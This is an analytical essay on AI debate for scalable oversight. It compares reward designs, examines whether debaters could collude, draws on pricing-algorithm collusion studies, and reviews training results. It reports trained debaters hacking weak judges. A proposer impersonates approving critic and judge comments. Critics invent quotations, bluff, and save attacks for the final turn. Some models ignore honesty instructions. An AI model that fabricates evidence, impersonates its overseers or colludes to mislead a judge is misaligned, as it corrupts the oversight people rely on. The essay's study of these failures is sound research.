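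Chen and colleagues only prompted the debaters and left training them on the mutual-information reward to future work. Their collaborative prompts also asked debaters to look for a weakness in their own claims and to state their confidence, so the prompts being compared differ in more than the debaters' goal. Prompting also doesn't show what training would produce. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on a competitive reward, it ended up nitpicking even when its prompt told it to be honest.

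### Shared rewards when the designer knows the answers

A designer who knows the right answer can give both debaters the same reward, ln q, where q is the judge's final probability for that answer. If the judge is well calibrated, the average rise in ln q over the debate equals the mutual information between the debate and the truth. The reward is therefore a practical version of Chen and colleagues' utility, applied to the debate as a whole. Because both debaters receive the same amount, the reward has no competitive part in Kalai and Kalai's split.

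The debaters don't see the label, but this reward still gives them a reason to share what they know. A debater who can move the judge to any probability does best by choosing the probability the debater believes, for the same reason that a forecaster scored with a logarithmic rule does best by reporting honestly.

If both debaters received q itself as their reward, a debater who thought one answer even slightly more likely would do best by making the judge certain of it, just as the linear rule leads a judge to report 0 or 1. A linear accuracy reward therefore encourages the overconfident claims that Chen and colleagues want to prevent.

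Even the logarithmic version rewards debaters for a correct verdict whether or not their arguments are honest. A debater who invents a quotation to support the right answer earns as much as one who finds an equally convincing real one.

With a shared reward, the debaters can also settle on an outcome that is worse for both of them. Suppose each holds half of a proof, and both receive ln q, where q is the probability the judge gives to the right answer. The judge gives it 0.5 after seeing neither half, 0.4 after seeing one half, which is confusing alone, and 0.9 after seeing both. If both debaters are silent, neither gains by speaking alone, because the reward would fall from −0.69 to −0.92. Silence is therefore an equilibrium, even though each would get −0.11 if both spoke. In a constant-sum game, no equilibrium can be worse than another for both players.

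In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use labels to train models for discussions without a judge. Each model gives an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10, sees what the others said, and revises. A majority vote decides the final answer. Each model's reward combines credit for a correct answer with a logarithmic score for its stated confidence.

The reward must include the part for correctness because, with the confidence score alone, a model that is unsure of its best answer could do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting almost no confidence in it. If its best answer has an even chance of being right, the weight on correctness must be at least 1.4 times the weight on the confidence score to prevent this. Each model's reward depends on its own answer, so it has reason to learn from good arguments but no direct reason to make them.

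### The judge's confidence as a substitute

Debate is meant for questions without labels, so the designer can't calculate q. The obvious substitute is the judge's confidence in the answer the judge prefers. Both debaters would then receive max(p, 1 − p), which is 0.5 when the judge is undecided and 1 when the judge is certain.

A perfectly calibrated judge is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, so rewarding its confidence is the same, on average, as rewarding its accuracy. But a judge that is calibrated on one set of debates may not stay calibrated as training changes the debates. Once the debaters learn arguments that raise the judge's confidence without providing evidence, the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls.

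Suppose A's answer is false and B's is true, but the judge initially finds A's more plausible. In the invented numbers below, p is the judge's probability that A is right.

| What the debaters do | p | Shared confidence, each | Shared accuracy (1 − p), each | Constant-sum: A, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add nothing | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70, 0.30 |
| B explains the flaw, A defends | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40, 0.60 |
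| Both explain the flaw | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20, 0.80 |
| Both support A's answer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 |

Under shared confidence, both debaters do best by supporting the false answer, so the reward encourages collusion and neither gains by opposing the other. Under shared accuracy, they do best by explaining the flaw together. Under the constant-sum reward, B has a reason to explain the flaw whatever A does.

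The confidence reward also discourages debaters from starting to correct a judge who leans the wrong way, because p has to pass through 0.5, where the reward is lowest. If B alone starts explaining the flaw, both rewards fall from 0.70 to 0.60. Training that makes small changes and keeps those that increase the reward would tend to push the judge further towards the answer the judge already favoured.

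As under the rule p², debaters who know nothing about the question can still gain by making the judge certain, for instance by agreeing to support the longer answer. Rewarding the drop in the judge's uncertainty instead of max(p, 1 − p) doesn't solve this problem, because a judge who is confidently wrong also has very little uncertainty.

### A payoff for agreement and disagreement

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) proposes a training reward that lies between a shared and a competitive reward. It is the proposer-critic reward introduced earlier as a remedy for critics who approve flawed solutions. The table again sets every amount to 1.

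| Critic's position | Outcome | Proposer | Critic | Common-interest part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disagrees | critic is right | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Disagrees | proposer is right | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Agrees | both are right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agrees | both are wrong | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The common-interest part is zero except when the debaters agree on a wrong solution. Their combined reward is zero whenever they disagree and can never rise above zero, so no pattern of agreement can make both of them better off than open dispute would. This is an advantage over the shared confidence reward.

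What the debaters learn depends on who decides that both were wrong. If the designer has labels and uses them to settle every outcome, a critic who believes the solution is correct with probability b expects

−(1 − b) from agreeing, and (1 − b) − b = 1 − 2b from disagreeing.

The critic does better by disagreeing whenever b, its probability that the solution is correct, is below two-thirds. A critic who thinks a solution is 60% likely to be correct would still object, since it expects −0.2 from objecting and −0.4 from agreeing. Without the shared loss, the critic would switch to agreeing at one half, so the loss that discourages false agreement also leads the critic to object to some solutions it thinks are probably correct.

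If the judge decides, a critic that expects its objection to fail may still approve a flawed solution, as the earlier calculation showed, and the judge may then accept it. This isn't collusion, because the proposer would have earned more from a dispute.

The designer could instead send a random tenth of the agreed solutions to a trusted checker and deduct 10 from each debater's reward when the checker finds a mistake. A critic that agrees to a solution it knows is flawed would then lose 1 on average. It can't lose more than that by objecting, even if the judge always sides with the proposer, so it has no reason to hide the flaw. This method needs labels for only a tenth of the agreements, though large and rare deductions would make the training signal noisy.

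Elasky and colleagues had not trained on this payoff when they described it. They planned to train debaters on both this game and a zero-sum one.

### What the critic added without training

Their published results come from prompted models. They used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, to measure how well the judge separated correct from incorrect solutions. The judge saw either the solution alone, the solution with further explanation from the proposer (consultancy), or a full debate with a critic.

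| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
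| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 without rebuttals, 0.575 with them |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight cases as successes for debate when compared with consultancy. Compared with giving the judge the solution alone, debate clearly helps in only the first four. With gpt-oss on mathematics, the proposer's explanations worsened the judge's performance, and the critic only restored it to its starting level.

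The results are still better than those of the dual-proposer design, in which Elasky and Nakasako found debate worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. More advocacy doesn't seem to explain the improvement. On code, Elasky and colleagues found that adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap between consultancy and debate for the larger Qwen models, though a simpler judge prompt cut the gap from 14 points to 7.

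In the original five pairings, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. Where debate failed, the judges tended to summarise what the critic said instead of checking it. For example, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

Even a successful judge may rely too much on the critic. For the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often just accepted the critic's view. This would be a serious problem if the judge's verdict also determined the critic's reward, because under the mixed payoff a false objection benefits the critic whenever it convinces the judge more than half the time. A critic facing a trusting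 judge would then learn to object to everything.

A commenter, apparently Julian Michael, whose earlier experiments the report has described, objected more broadly that the design sounded less like adversarial debate than like a grader with extra scaffolding. He argued that research on scalable oversight needs to test the adversarial setting. He also worried that macro-F1 favours a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debate isn't adversarial. They answered the worry about macro-F1 by showing that, for the larger Qwen models on code, random verdicts in the same proportions would produce a macro-F1 gap of only about 1 point between debate and consultancy, compared with the 14 points they observed.

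### A critic trained to bring the judge to the truth

Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on an accuracy reward in a side experiment to their main work on competitive debate. They kept the proposer and the judge fixed, trained the critic using the true labels of mathematics solutions, and tried two rewards.

- One rewarded the critic for classifying the proposer's solution correctly, with no need to persuade anybody.
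- The other rewarded it for getting the judge to the right verdict. The critic had to support correct solutions and refute wrong ones.

The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, even on problems outside its training set, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge. Kenton and colleagues give learning curves without final figures and caution that the two rewards aren't directly comparable. Still, the critic's success at classification suggests that its slow improvement wasn't due to an inability to recognise the truth.

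They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that arguments may have changed its answer too rarely. Either would weaken the training signal. A critic that classifies solutions gets the full increase in reward when it changes a wrong assessment to a right one. By contrast, when a better argument raises the judge's correct votes from three out of eight to five, a reward based on the vote share rises by only 0.25, and chance variation can hide a change of that size.

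The experiment shows that a shared accuracy reward can be hard to learn from even when its incentives are right. It doesn't test whether two debaters can learn to help each other, because the proposer never changed. A proposer trained on the same reward might have learned to write solutions easier to assess, which would also have made the critic's task easier.

### Matching the reward to the available checks

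Chen and colleagues are right that competition gives a debater with a bad case a reason to mislead the judge. A shared accuracy reward removes that reason, but the designer needs labels to compute it. As Kenton and colleagues point out, a designer with labels could use them to train the model's answers directly, without any debate. The shared reward is therefore mainly useful for teaching critics to explain errors on questions with known answers, in the hope that they will do the same on other questions.

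Without labels or trusted checks, the constant-sum reward is safer than shared confidence. When the judge leans towards a false answer, the constant-sum reward gives the other debater a reason to point out the error, while shared confidence gives both debaters a reason to keep quiet. The constant-sum reward still doesn't guarantee that the truth wins.

A designer with labels for some questions can combine the two approaches. Suppose a share s of the questions have labels, and on those both debaters receive the judge's probability for the correct answer. On the rest they receive p and 1 − p. If A's answer is false, B's is true, and the debaters can't tell which questions have labels, their average rewards are

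A: s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p = s + (1 − 2s)p

B: 1 − p.

B's incentive to expose the false answer is as strong as in the constant-sum game. With labels for a tenth of the questions, A's incentive to defend the false answer falls by a fifth. The combined reward rises only as the judge becomes more accurate, so the debaters cannot both gain by misleading the judge. If they learn to recognise the labelled questions, they still play the constant-sum game on all the others.

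## Whether trained debaters would learn to cooperate

Even if a reward lets both debaters gain by holding back attacks on each other, training may not teach them to do so. Training changes a model in small steps, based on the rewards its own speeches earned, and those steps may lead away from play that would benefit both debaters. The direction depends partly on which rewards training credits to each speech and partly on how the model behaves at the start.

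### Short-sighted training

Demski answered the worry about collusion by arguing that short-sighted training, which credits each move only with its immediate reward, would lead the debaters to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. He thought people who worried about collusion were imagining training as too much like a person. He granted that some training methods would not have this effect and said designers would have to avoid them.

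We can test this on the earlier game of attacking and sparing, in which each debater receives a bonus b if neither reveals the other's flaw. Suppose A spares B in a share x of debates, and B spares A in a share y. By sparing instead of attacking, each debater changes its average reward by

A: b × y − 0.4

B: b × x − 0.3.

At b = 0.2, both expressions are negative for every x and y. Even if the debaters start by sparing each other in nine debates out of ten, training pushes both towards attacking, as Demski said it would.

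At b = 0.5, A earns more by sparing B than by attacking if B spares A more than 80% of the time, and B earns more by sparing A if A spares B more than 60% of the time. Debaters who start by sparing each other in nine debates out of ten will learn to do it always, while those who start at one in two will learn to attack. Short-sightedness doesn't stop the first pair from cooperating, because sparing earns the higher immediate reward. It helps even less when debaters share a large bonus for the quality of the whole debate, since silence can then be the better choice whatever the opponent does.

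*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats debate as a repeated game whose rewards need not sum to a constant. It uses external regret, which is how much more a debater would have earned by repeating the best single move against the moves its opponent actually made. If both debaters' average regret shrinks to zero, their record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which neither would gain by committing to one move in advance.

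At b = 0.2, only constant mutual attack meets that condition, because always attacking would have scored higher than any record that includes some sparing. At b = 0.5, constant mutual sparing also meets it, as does a record that switches between mutual attack and mutual sparing. The result applies to idealised learners, because keeping regret low over a huge set of possible statements requires a procedure that finds the best reply to a slightly randomised version of the opponent's past play. Language-model training can only approximate such a procedure.

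"Immediate reward" also needs a definition when the judge gives only one verdict, at the end of the debate. Individual speeches have no reward of their own, so training must credit each one with the verdict, and the shortest workable horizon is one whole debate. This horizon still rules out credit for favours returned in later debates.

Demski mentioned one more gap in his argument. Short-sighted training doesn't guarantee a short-sighted model, because a trained model might come to pursue its own goal over a longer period. He thought this would need a remedy that isn't specific to debate.

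### One model on both sides

In self-play, one set of weights produces both debaters' speeches, so an update that makes the model more willing to attack as A will usually make it more willing to attack as B. The designer has to choose the reward for each speech, which could be that of the debater who gave it or, since one model wrote the entire debate, the total of both debaters' rewards.

The choice can reverse what the model learns. The table shows, for the earlier example with quality bonuses, how exposing the opponent's flaw changes each kind of credit. These changes don't depend on what the opponent does.

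| Reward | Change in the debater's own reward | Change in the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict only | +0.10 | 0 |
| Verdict and separate bonuses | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| Verdict and a shared bonus | −0.05 | −0.30 |

With separate bonuses, a model learns to expose flaws if it is credited with each role's own reward, but to hide them if credited with the total of both rewards. That total is twice the common-interest part in Kalai and Kalai's split. The competitive part cancels out, so crediting the total trains the model only on the debaters' common interest. When the rewards have a constant sum, every debate earns the same total, and the model gets no training signal.

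A designer could unintentionally reward the debaters' total, for example by running several versions of a model against themselves and keeping the one with the highest average reward. With separate bonuses, a version that always exposes flaws averages 0.65 and one that never does averages 0.80, so the designer would keep the one that never exposes flaws. Training on each role's own reward instead lowers the average from 0.80 to 0.65 as the model learns to expose flaws. A falling average reward can therefore be a sign that the debaters are still opposed.

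Crediting each role separately also assumes that the two copies make their random choices independently. If they shared a source of randomness and always made the same choice, the training debates would include only those in which both were silent and earned 0.80, or both attacked and earned 0.65. Silence would then look like the better move, even though each speech received only its own debater's reward. Sampling the two debaters' choices independently avoids this.

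Wells and colleagues, who trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics in 2026, kept the roles apart in another way. They ran eight debates on each problem and subtracted each role's average reward over the eight from each of that role's rewards. Like adding a fixed amount to a debater's reward, this doesn't change either side's best replies. Because each reward is included in the average, the expected update is an eighth smaller, but its direction is the same.

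Comparing rewards within each role reduces noise. Suppose the critic earns 0.8 on average and the proposer 0.2. Measured against the overall average of 0.5, a typical critique looks good and a typical solution looks bad, whatever they contain. These errors cancel out over many debates, but they slow learning. Comparing within roles removes them, but it doesn't remove an interest the debaters share. With the shared bonus, exposing a flaw would still score 0.05 less than staying silent.

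### What pricing algorithms have learned

Controlled evidence on learned cooperation comes mostly from simulated markets. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) uses "collusion" for outcomes in which agents earn more than they would in equilibrium, at the expense of a third party. That third party is the customer in a market and would be the judge in a debate.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied sellers that set prices by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each situation. In every period, two sellers chose among 15 prices, knowing only what both had charged in the period before. A profit one period later counted for 95% as much as the same profit now. Each experiment had 1,000 separate sessions, and a session normally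 ended when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

The sellers could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. Their profits were still 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the joint-monopoly level, depending on the learning settings. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the figure was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

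Sellers lost most of the gain when they were short-sighted. When a profit one period later counted for only 35% as much as a profit now, the gain fell to 16%, and the coarse list of prices alone could explain about 12%. Sellers with no memory of past prices also gained little. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) found a similar pattern with the same kind of learner. Its average collusion index rose from 0.20 when the next period counted for 10% to 0.65 when it counted for 95%.

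Calvano and colleagues attribute the high prices to punishment. When they forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to the old level, usually after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that was forced to cut its price lost money as a result.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute this explanation. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market and reproduced both the high prices and the response to a price cut. They then froze the learned strategies and, instead of testing one cut, calculated each seller's best possible departure from its strategy. That departure would have raised the seller's profits by 17.5% on average. In 960 of the pairs, forcing a seller to raise its price also led its rival to cut, which would make little sense as a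 way to deter undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the high prices lasted because the sellers never tried the better strategy.

If they are right, cooperation doesn't require patience or threats, and Demski's remedy is weaker than it looks. Some earlier work they summarise suggests the same, since it found high prices among learners that were short-sighted or could not punish a rival. In one of those studies, prices fell to the competitive level once short-sighted sellers also updated their estimates for the prices they had not charged. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) finds that cooperation between sellers without memory always breaks down eventually, but that the time this takes grows faster than exponentially with the weight on future profits. A training run could therefore end while the debaters are still cooperating.

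A debater could stop raising objections for the same reason. If a critic almost never objects, training rarely samples an objection and so provides little evidence that objecting increases its reward, even when the reward is constant-sum. The designer can guard against this by making sure that training keeps sampling critiques that raise objections.

### Language models as sellers

Unlike Q-learning sellers, language models start with some habits. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 in a similar market. They instructed each copy to maximise long-run profit and gave it the prices from the last 100 periods and the notes it had written. They ran 21 sessions of 300 periods with each of two prompts, without training the models on the game.

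Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The prompt that repeated the goal of profit brought total profits close to those of a monopoly, while the prompt that mentioned selling more by charging less led to lower prices. The models' notes included concerns about price wars. To test whether these concerns affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to an early period of a session and replaced one seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This led to substantially higher prices. They also report that their main findings hold for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

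In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested short-sightedness directly by setting each seller's time horizon in its prompt, using the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
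| Two patient, one a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Five patient | 3% |

The top row is the best support for Demski's argument, but it comes from a game in which undercutting a rival brings an immediate gain. It supports him in the prisoner's dilemma but has no bearing on rewards that make sparing the opponent the best immediate reply. Under those rewards, Fish and colleagues' result is more worrying. Debaters are language models too, and a model with a habit of avoiding conflict might start above the thresholds of 60% and 80%, and training would then strengthen the habit. Kenton and colleagues' critic lost its early habit of conceding, but it received no reward for conceding.

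### How far the evidence carries over to debate

All these sellers faced the same rival for hundreds of periods or more, and most could see the rival's past prices. A debater in self-play usually starts each debate with no memory of the last one, so it can punish an opponent only for attacks made in the same debate.

Scoring each statement makes that possible, because the debate itself becomes a repeated game. Suppose the debaters play the game with b = 0.2 several times in one debate and add up their rewards, and each threatens to attack for the rest of the debate once the other attacks. If δ is the chance of another exchange, A does better to keep the peace when

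0.7 ≥ 0.9(1 − δ) + 0.6δ,

which means that δ must be at least two-thirds. B needs only one-quarter. An open-ended debate with at least three exchanges on average would therefore be long enough for the threat to work on patient debaters. With a single verdict at the end, there are no separate rewards to add up.

Sellers can also see when a rival undercuts them, but a debater can't be sure whether its opponent held back an objection or missed the flaw. Keppo and colleagues found much weaker cooperation when one seller had less market data, which suggests that this uncertainty would make a truce harder to keep. The uncertainty is smaller between copies of one model, since each can estimate what the other noticed from what it would have noticed itself.

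Self-play, however, favors cooperation because the partner never changes. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers from different training runs and stopped them from learning further, the index of collusion fell from 0.67 to 0.13. In an earlier experiment, Calvano and colleagues let the rematched sellers keep learning, and the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered.

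Debate researchers could test for learned cooperation by training several debaters separately, freezing them, and matching them with both their training partners and each other on questions with known answers. If debaters expose more real flaws when matched with unfamiliar opponents than with their training partners, the partners had learned to go easy on each other. The test would miss a cooperative habit that all the debaters had inherited from the same original language model.

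### Cooperation when the rewards are zero-sum

In the cases so far, debaters could cooperate only if the sum of their rewards could vary. But a commenter on Kovařík's 2020 post against such rewards argued that two AI systems with exactly opposite goals can still cooperate if they hold different beliefs.

Suppose the loser of a bet pays the winner 1. A thinks that the event will happen with probability 0.8, and B thinks 0.3. If A bets on the event and B against it, they expect to gain

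A: 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

B: 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

As with the difference of scores, both expect to profit although the payments add up to 0. In a debate, the event might be the judge accepting a doubtful statistic. Each debater could then be glad to let the verdict depend on the statistic and not show the judge the rest of the evidence.

Kovařík agreed that this can happen. If one person believes something is chocolate and an enemy believes it is poison, both will be happy for the first person to eat it. But he had assumed that the debaters are copies of one model, which would remove most such cases. The rest would require the copies to diverge during the debate. He couldn't see how that would happen, though he admitted that this was not a strong argument.

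Copies can differ if each reasons privately or is told to defend a different answer. Training limits the damage on questions that recur. If the judge accepts such statistics 80% of the time, B loses 0.6 on average and learns to refuse the bet. Two debaters built from different models would disagree more, so there would be more bets that both want to make.

The same commenter described debaters whose learned goals differ from their reward. Suppose a person rewards a debater by pressing a button. In training, a finger near the button, the movement of the button and a current in the wire always occur together, so a model could learn to value any of them. If one debater wants a finger near the button and the other wants no current in the wire, cutting the wire and then touching the button would satisfy both. The recorded rewards would still be zero-sum, but the debaters would no longer be opposed.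 The commenter thought debate could work with either goal if both debaters had the same one.

In another of the commenter's examples, each debater wants a high voltage in its own wire, and the person can send one volt to either. The debaters could work together to persuade the person to connect both wires to a stronger power source. Making them copies of each other doesn't prevent this, because both already have the same kind of goal. A more ordinary case is a debater that has learned to value the judge's praise for its own arguments, since the judge can praise both debaters even though only one can win.

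Kovařík replied that his post was about a narrower question, and separated three problems that a designer has to solve.

- Each debater's only final goal must be to have the judge select it as the winner, and it must pursue that goal only through words.
- Given this, the debaters must compete to show that their own answer is better. They must not jointly persuade the judge to reward both, and each must be able and willing to stop the other from manipulating the judge.
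- Given both of these, the debaters must convince the judge only of things that are safe and useful.

His argument for zero-sum rewards is about the middle problem, which a varying sum would make worse. The examples with buttons and wires illustrate the top problem, which he considered a problem for any advanced AI system, with or without an opponent.

The commenter had hoped that opposition would help there too, since in a perfectly zero-sum game any strange outcome would be bad for at least one debater, which could try to block it. Kovařík thought that a designer who relies on the other debater to block such outcomes has already made a mistake. The opponent blocks an outcome only if its learned goal gives it a reason to, and a designer who isn't sure what goal one debater has learned can't be sure about its copy's goal either.

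## What training with constant-sum rewards has shown

Two early projects trained debaters on questions about long stories that only the debaters could read, not the judge. In 2023, Anthropic trained versions of its model Claude 2, and the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. But Anthropic was also training the judge on the correct answers, and it found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. A year later, Arnesen and colleagues kept the judge fixed and gave the debaters no correct answers to learn from. The judge still became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved. It showed no such improvement when a single model learned to defend an answer without an opponent. In both projects the designers assigned each debater an answer, so training could help the judge choose between two answers but couldn't improve the answers.

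### Debate against single-player training

Kenton and colleagues let the model they were training choose its own answer. This model, of the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both proposer and critic. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was the judge and was not trained. Apart from penalties for length and format, the two players' rewards were their vote shares, r and 1 − r. The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge could solve about two-thirds of them unaided. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

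For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained the same model with the same judge but no critic. They also trained it directly on the correct answers. In the other runs, they used these answers only to measure results.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge's votes after a debate | 74.7% | 4 |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 1 |

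Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the correct answers. What happened after accuracy peaked matters more in practice, because a designer who has no correct answers can't see the peak and so can't stop training at the right moment. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less related to correctness. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak and the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

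The solutions written without a critic show how the judge went wrong. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the question is how many typing orders remain possible after lunch. The proposer assumed that the ninth letter arrives straight after lunch and is typed first, which gives 128 orders. The correct answer is 704, because that letter may already have been typed or may arrive later. The proposer also included approving comments in its solution, written as if they came from the critic and the judge, and the judge accepted the answer. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained this kind of impersonation. Over the same training, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Late in debate training, the proposer still took shortcuts but no longer used these tricks.

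The exact figures are uncertain for several reasons. Kenton and colleagues picked the best point of each run and pooled the results within each group. The four debate runs behaved similarly but weren't repeats of one another, since three used different word limits and one used a different prompt. From the pooled data, they calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. The 45% is also sensitive to the single run on correct answers. It would be 37% if that run had peaked one point higher and 57% if it had peaked one point lower.

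Slower learning might explain part of the difference. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. They don't describe a single-player run with the same reduced rate, so smaller updates could have caused some of the delay in judge hacking. Slower learning is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the proposer reached a higher accuracy in debate and then stopped improving about 40% of the way through.

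In a constant-sum game, the reward can't show when learning stops, because players who improve equally keep the same shares of the votes. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each version of the proposer and the critic with opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. The critic made clear progress for about the first quarter of training and the proposer for about the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the results gave no clear sign that the players were cycling through strategies that beat one another in turn.

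### Weaker judges and dishonest prompts

A judge that can solve two-thirds of the problems doesn't depend heavily on the debaters. To make it more dependent, Kenton and colleagues switched off its private reasoning and limited its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. This weakened judge stayed reliable longest when the proposer could rebut the critique, less long with only a critique, and the shortest time without a critic. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate under the weakened judge as it was under the standard judge with only a critique. The standard judge gained nothing from a rebuttal, probably because it was already reliable.

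The debates themselves were less encouraging. The critic mostly bluffed when facing the weakened judge. It invented quotations from the solution, claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and used capital letters for emphasis, and the judge was easily swayed. When the proposer could reply, it also used capitals and accusations, but the judge focused more on the mathematics in its short verdicts.

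As with the standard judge, the reward had overridden the critic's instruction to be honest. Kenton and colleagues also tried telling the proposer to give wrong final answers. In some runs with the weakened judge, they also told the critic to defend wrong solutions and attack correct ones. If both players followed these instructions, they would both argue for a false answer.

At the start of training, the proposer did give wrong answers, and the critic often missed obvious errors or accepted them. By the end, the proposer ignored its instruction and solved the problems about as well as it did under the normal prompt, but the critic kept inventing errors and bluffing.

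The reward can account for both changes. A critic loses votes when it defends a wrong solution but gains them when it persuades the judge that a correct solution is wrong, so training discourages only the first of these prompted behaviors. The proposer, though, also abandoned its instruction in single-player training, so its recovery didn't require an opponent. Kenton and colleagues call prompted dishonesty a mild test, because a model may give up an instruction more easily than a goal it has learned.

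### Better proposals and a worse judge

Wells and colleagues found a more severe form of the same problem. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to play proposer and critic in a zero-sum game. In most reported comparisons that used a weak judge, the judge was an older 8-billion-parameter model. In the longer of their two formats, the proposer gave a solution, the critic attacked it, the proposer replied, and the critic spoke again.

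With the weak judge, debate produced more accurate proposals than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on correct answers. In the longer format, however, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic learned to call every solution inadequate in strong, emotive language. It also learned to agree with the proposer in its opening critique and then condemn the solution in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. A stronger judge showed a similar but slower decline, and with that judge the different training methods produced similar accuracy.

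Wells and colleagues treat the gain in accuracy as an early sign, because the results come from one random seed and they had spent more effort on the prompts for debate than for the single-player comparison. The critic's behaviour is easier to explain, since the critic always earned more when the judge rejected the solution and always had the last word.

The proposals could improve while the judge got worse because training compares several solutions to the same problem, so it depends on how much more a correct solution earns than a wrong one. Here is an invented example in which three-quarters of the solutions are correct.

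| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Difference | Judge's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the critic learns harsh attacks | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 77.5% |
| Afterwards | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 52.5% |

The judge's accuracy drops by 25 points, but a correct solution still earns 0.3 more than a wrong one on average, so the proposer has as much reason to be right as before. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, also argues that proposals can improve even if the judge's accuracy doesn't rise, as long as its verdicts remain informative on average.

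### Misleading the judge alone

A constant-sum reward removes the debaters' joint motive to mislead the judge, but each debater still has a motive of its own. A critic can invent an error to move votes from the proposer to itself, and the two rewards will still sum to 1. The reward also gives a debater who is falsely attacked a reason to expose the attack, but this helps only if that debater has a turn to reply and the judge can follow the reply.

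This fits the differences between formats. With one solution and one critique, the proposer can't answer a bluff, and the weakened judge did better once the proposer could reply. In Wells and colleagues' longer format, the proposer could reply to the opening critique, so the critic saved its attack for the end. Wells and colleagues suggest having both debaters write their final statements at the same time, which would remove the critic's advantage from speaking last without changing the sum of the rewards. They also suggest penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. That would keep the sum constant only if the proposer received what the critic lost.

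In a post about their experiments, Kenton and colleagues write that debate training can start with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude, and train them in a way that locally prevents collusion. Their critic tended to concede early in training but later stopped, which is consistent with this. But neither they nor Wells and colleagues trained debaters under a reward that both sides could raise through concessions, so the change can't be attributed to the constant sum alone. A critic whose own reward rises with every rejection would stop conceding regardless of the proposer's reward.

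Researchers disagree about how much a dishonest critic matters. Kenton and colleagues plan to use only the proposer's solution after training. In their post, they compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who should make the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, a lie from the critic is acceptable if it leads to better solutions, and a proposer who has to withstand unfair attacks may learn to write especially clear solutions. Wells and colleagues, however, think the judge hacking may be their most important observation.

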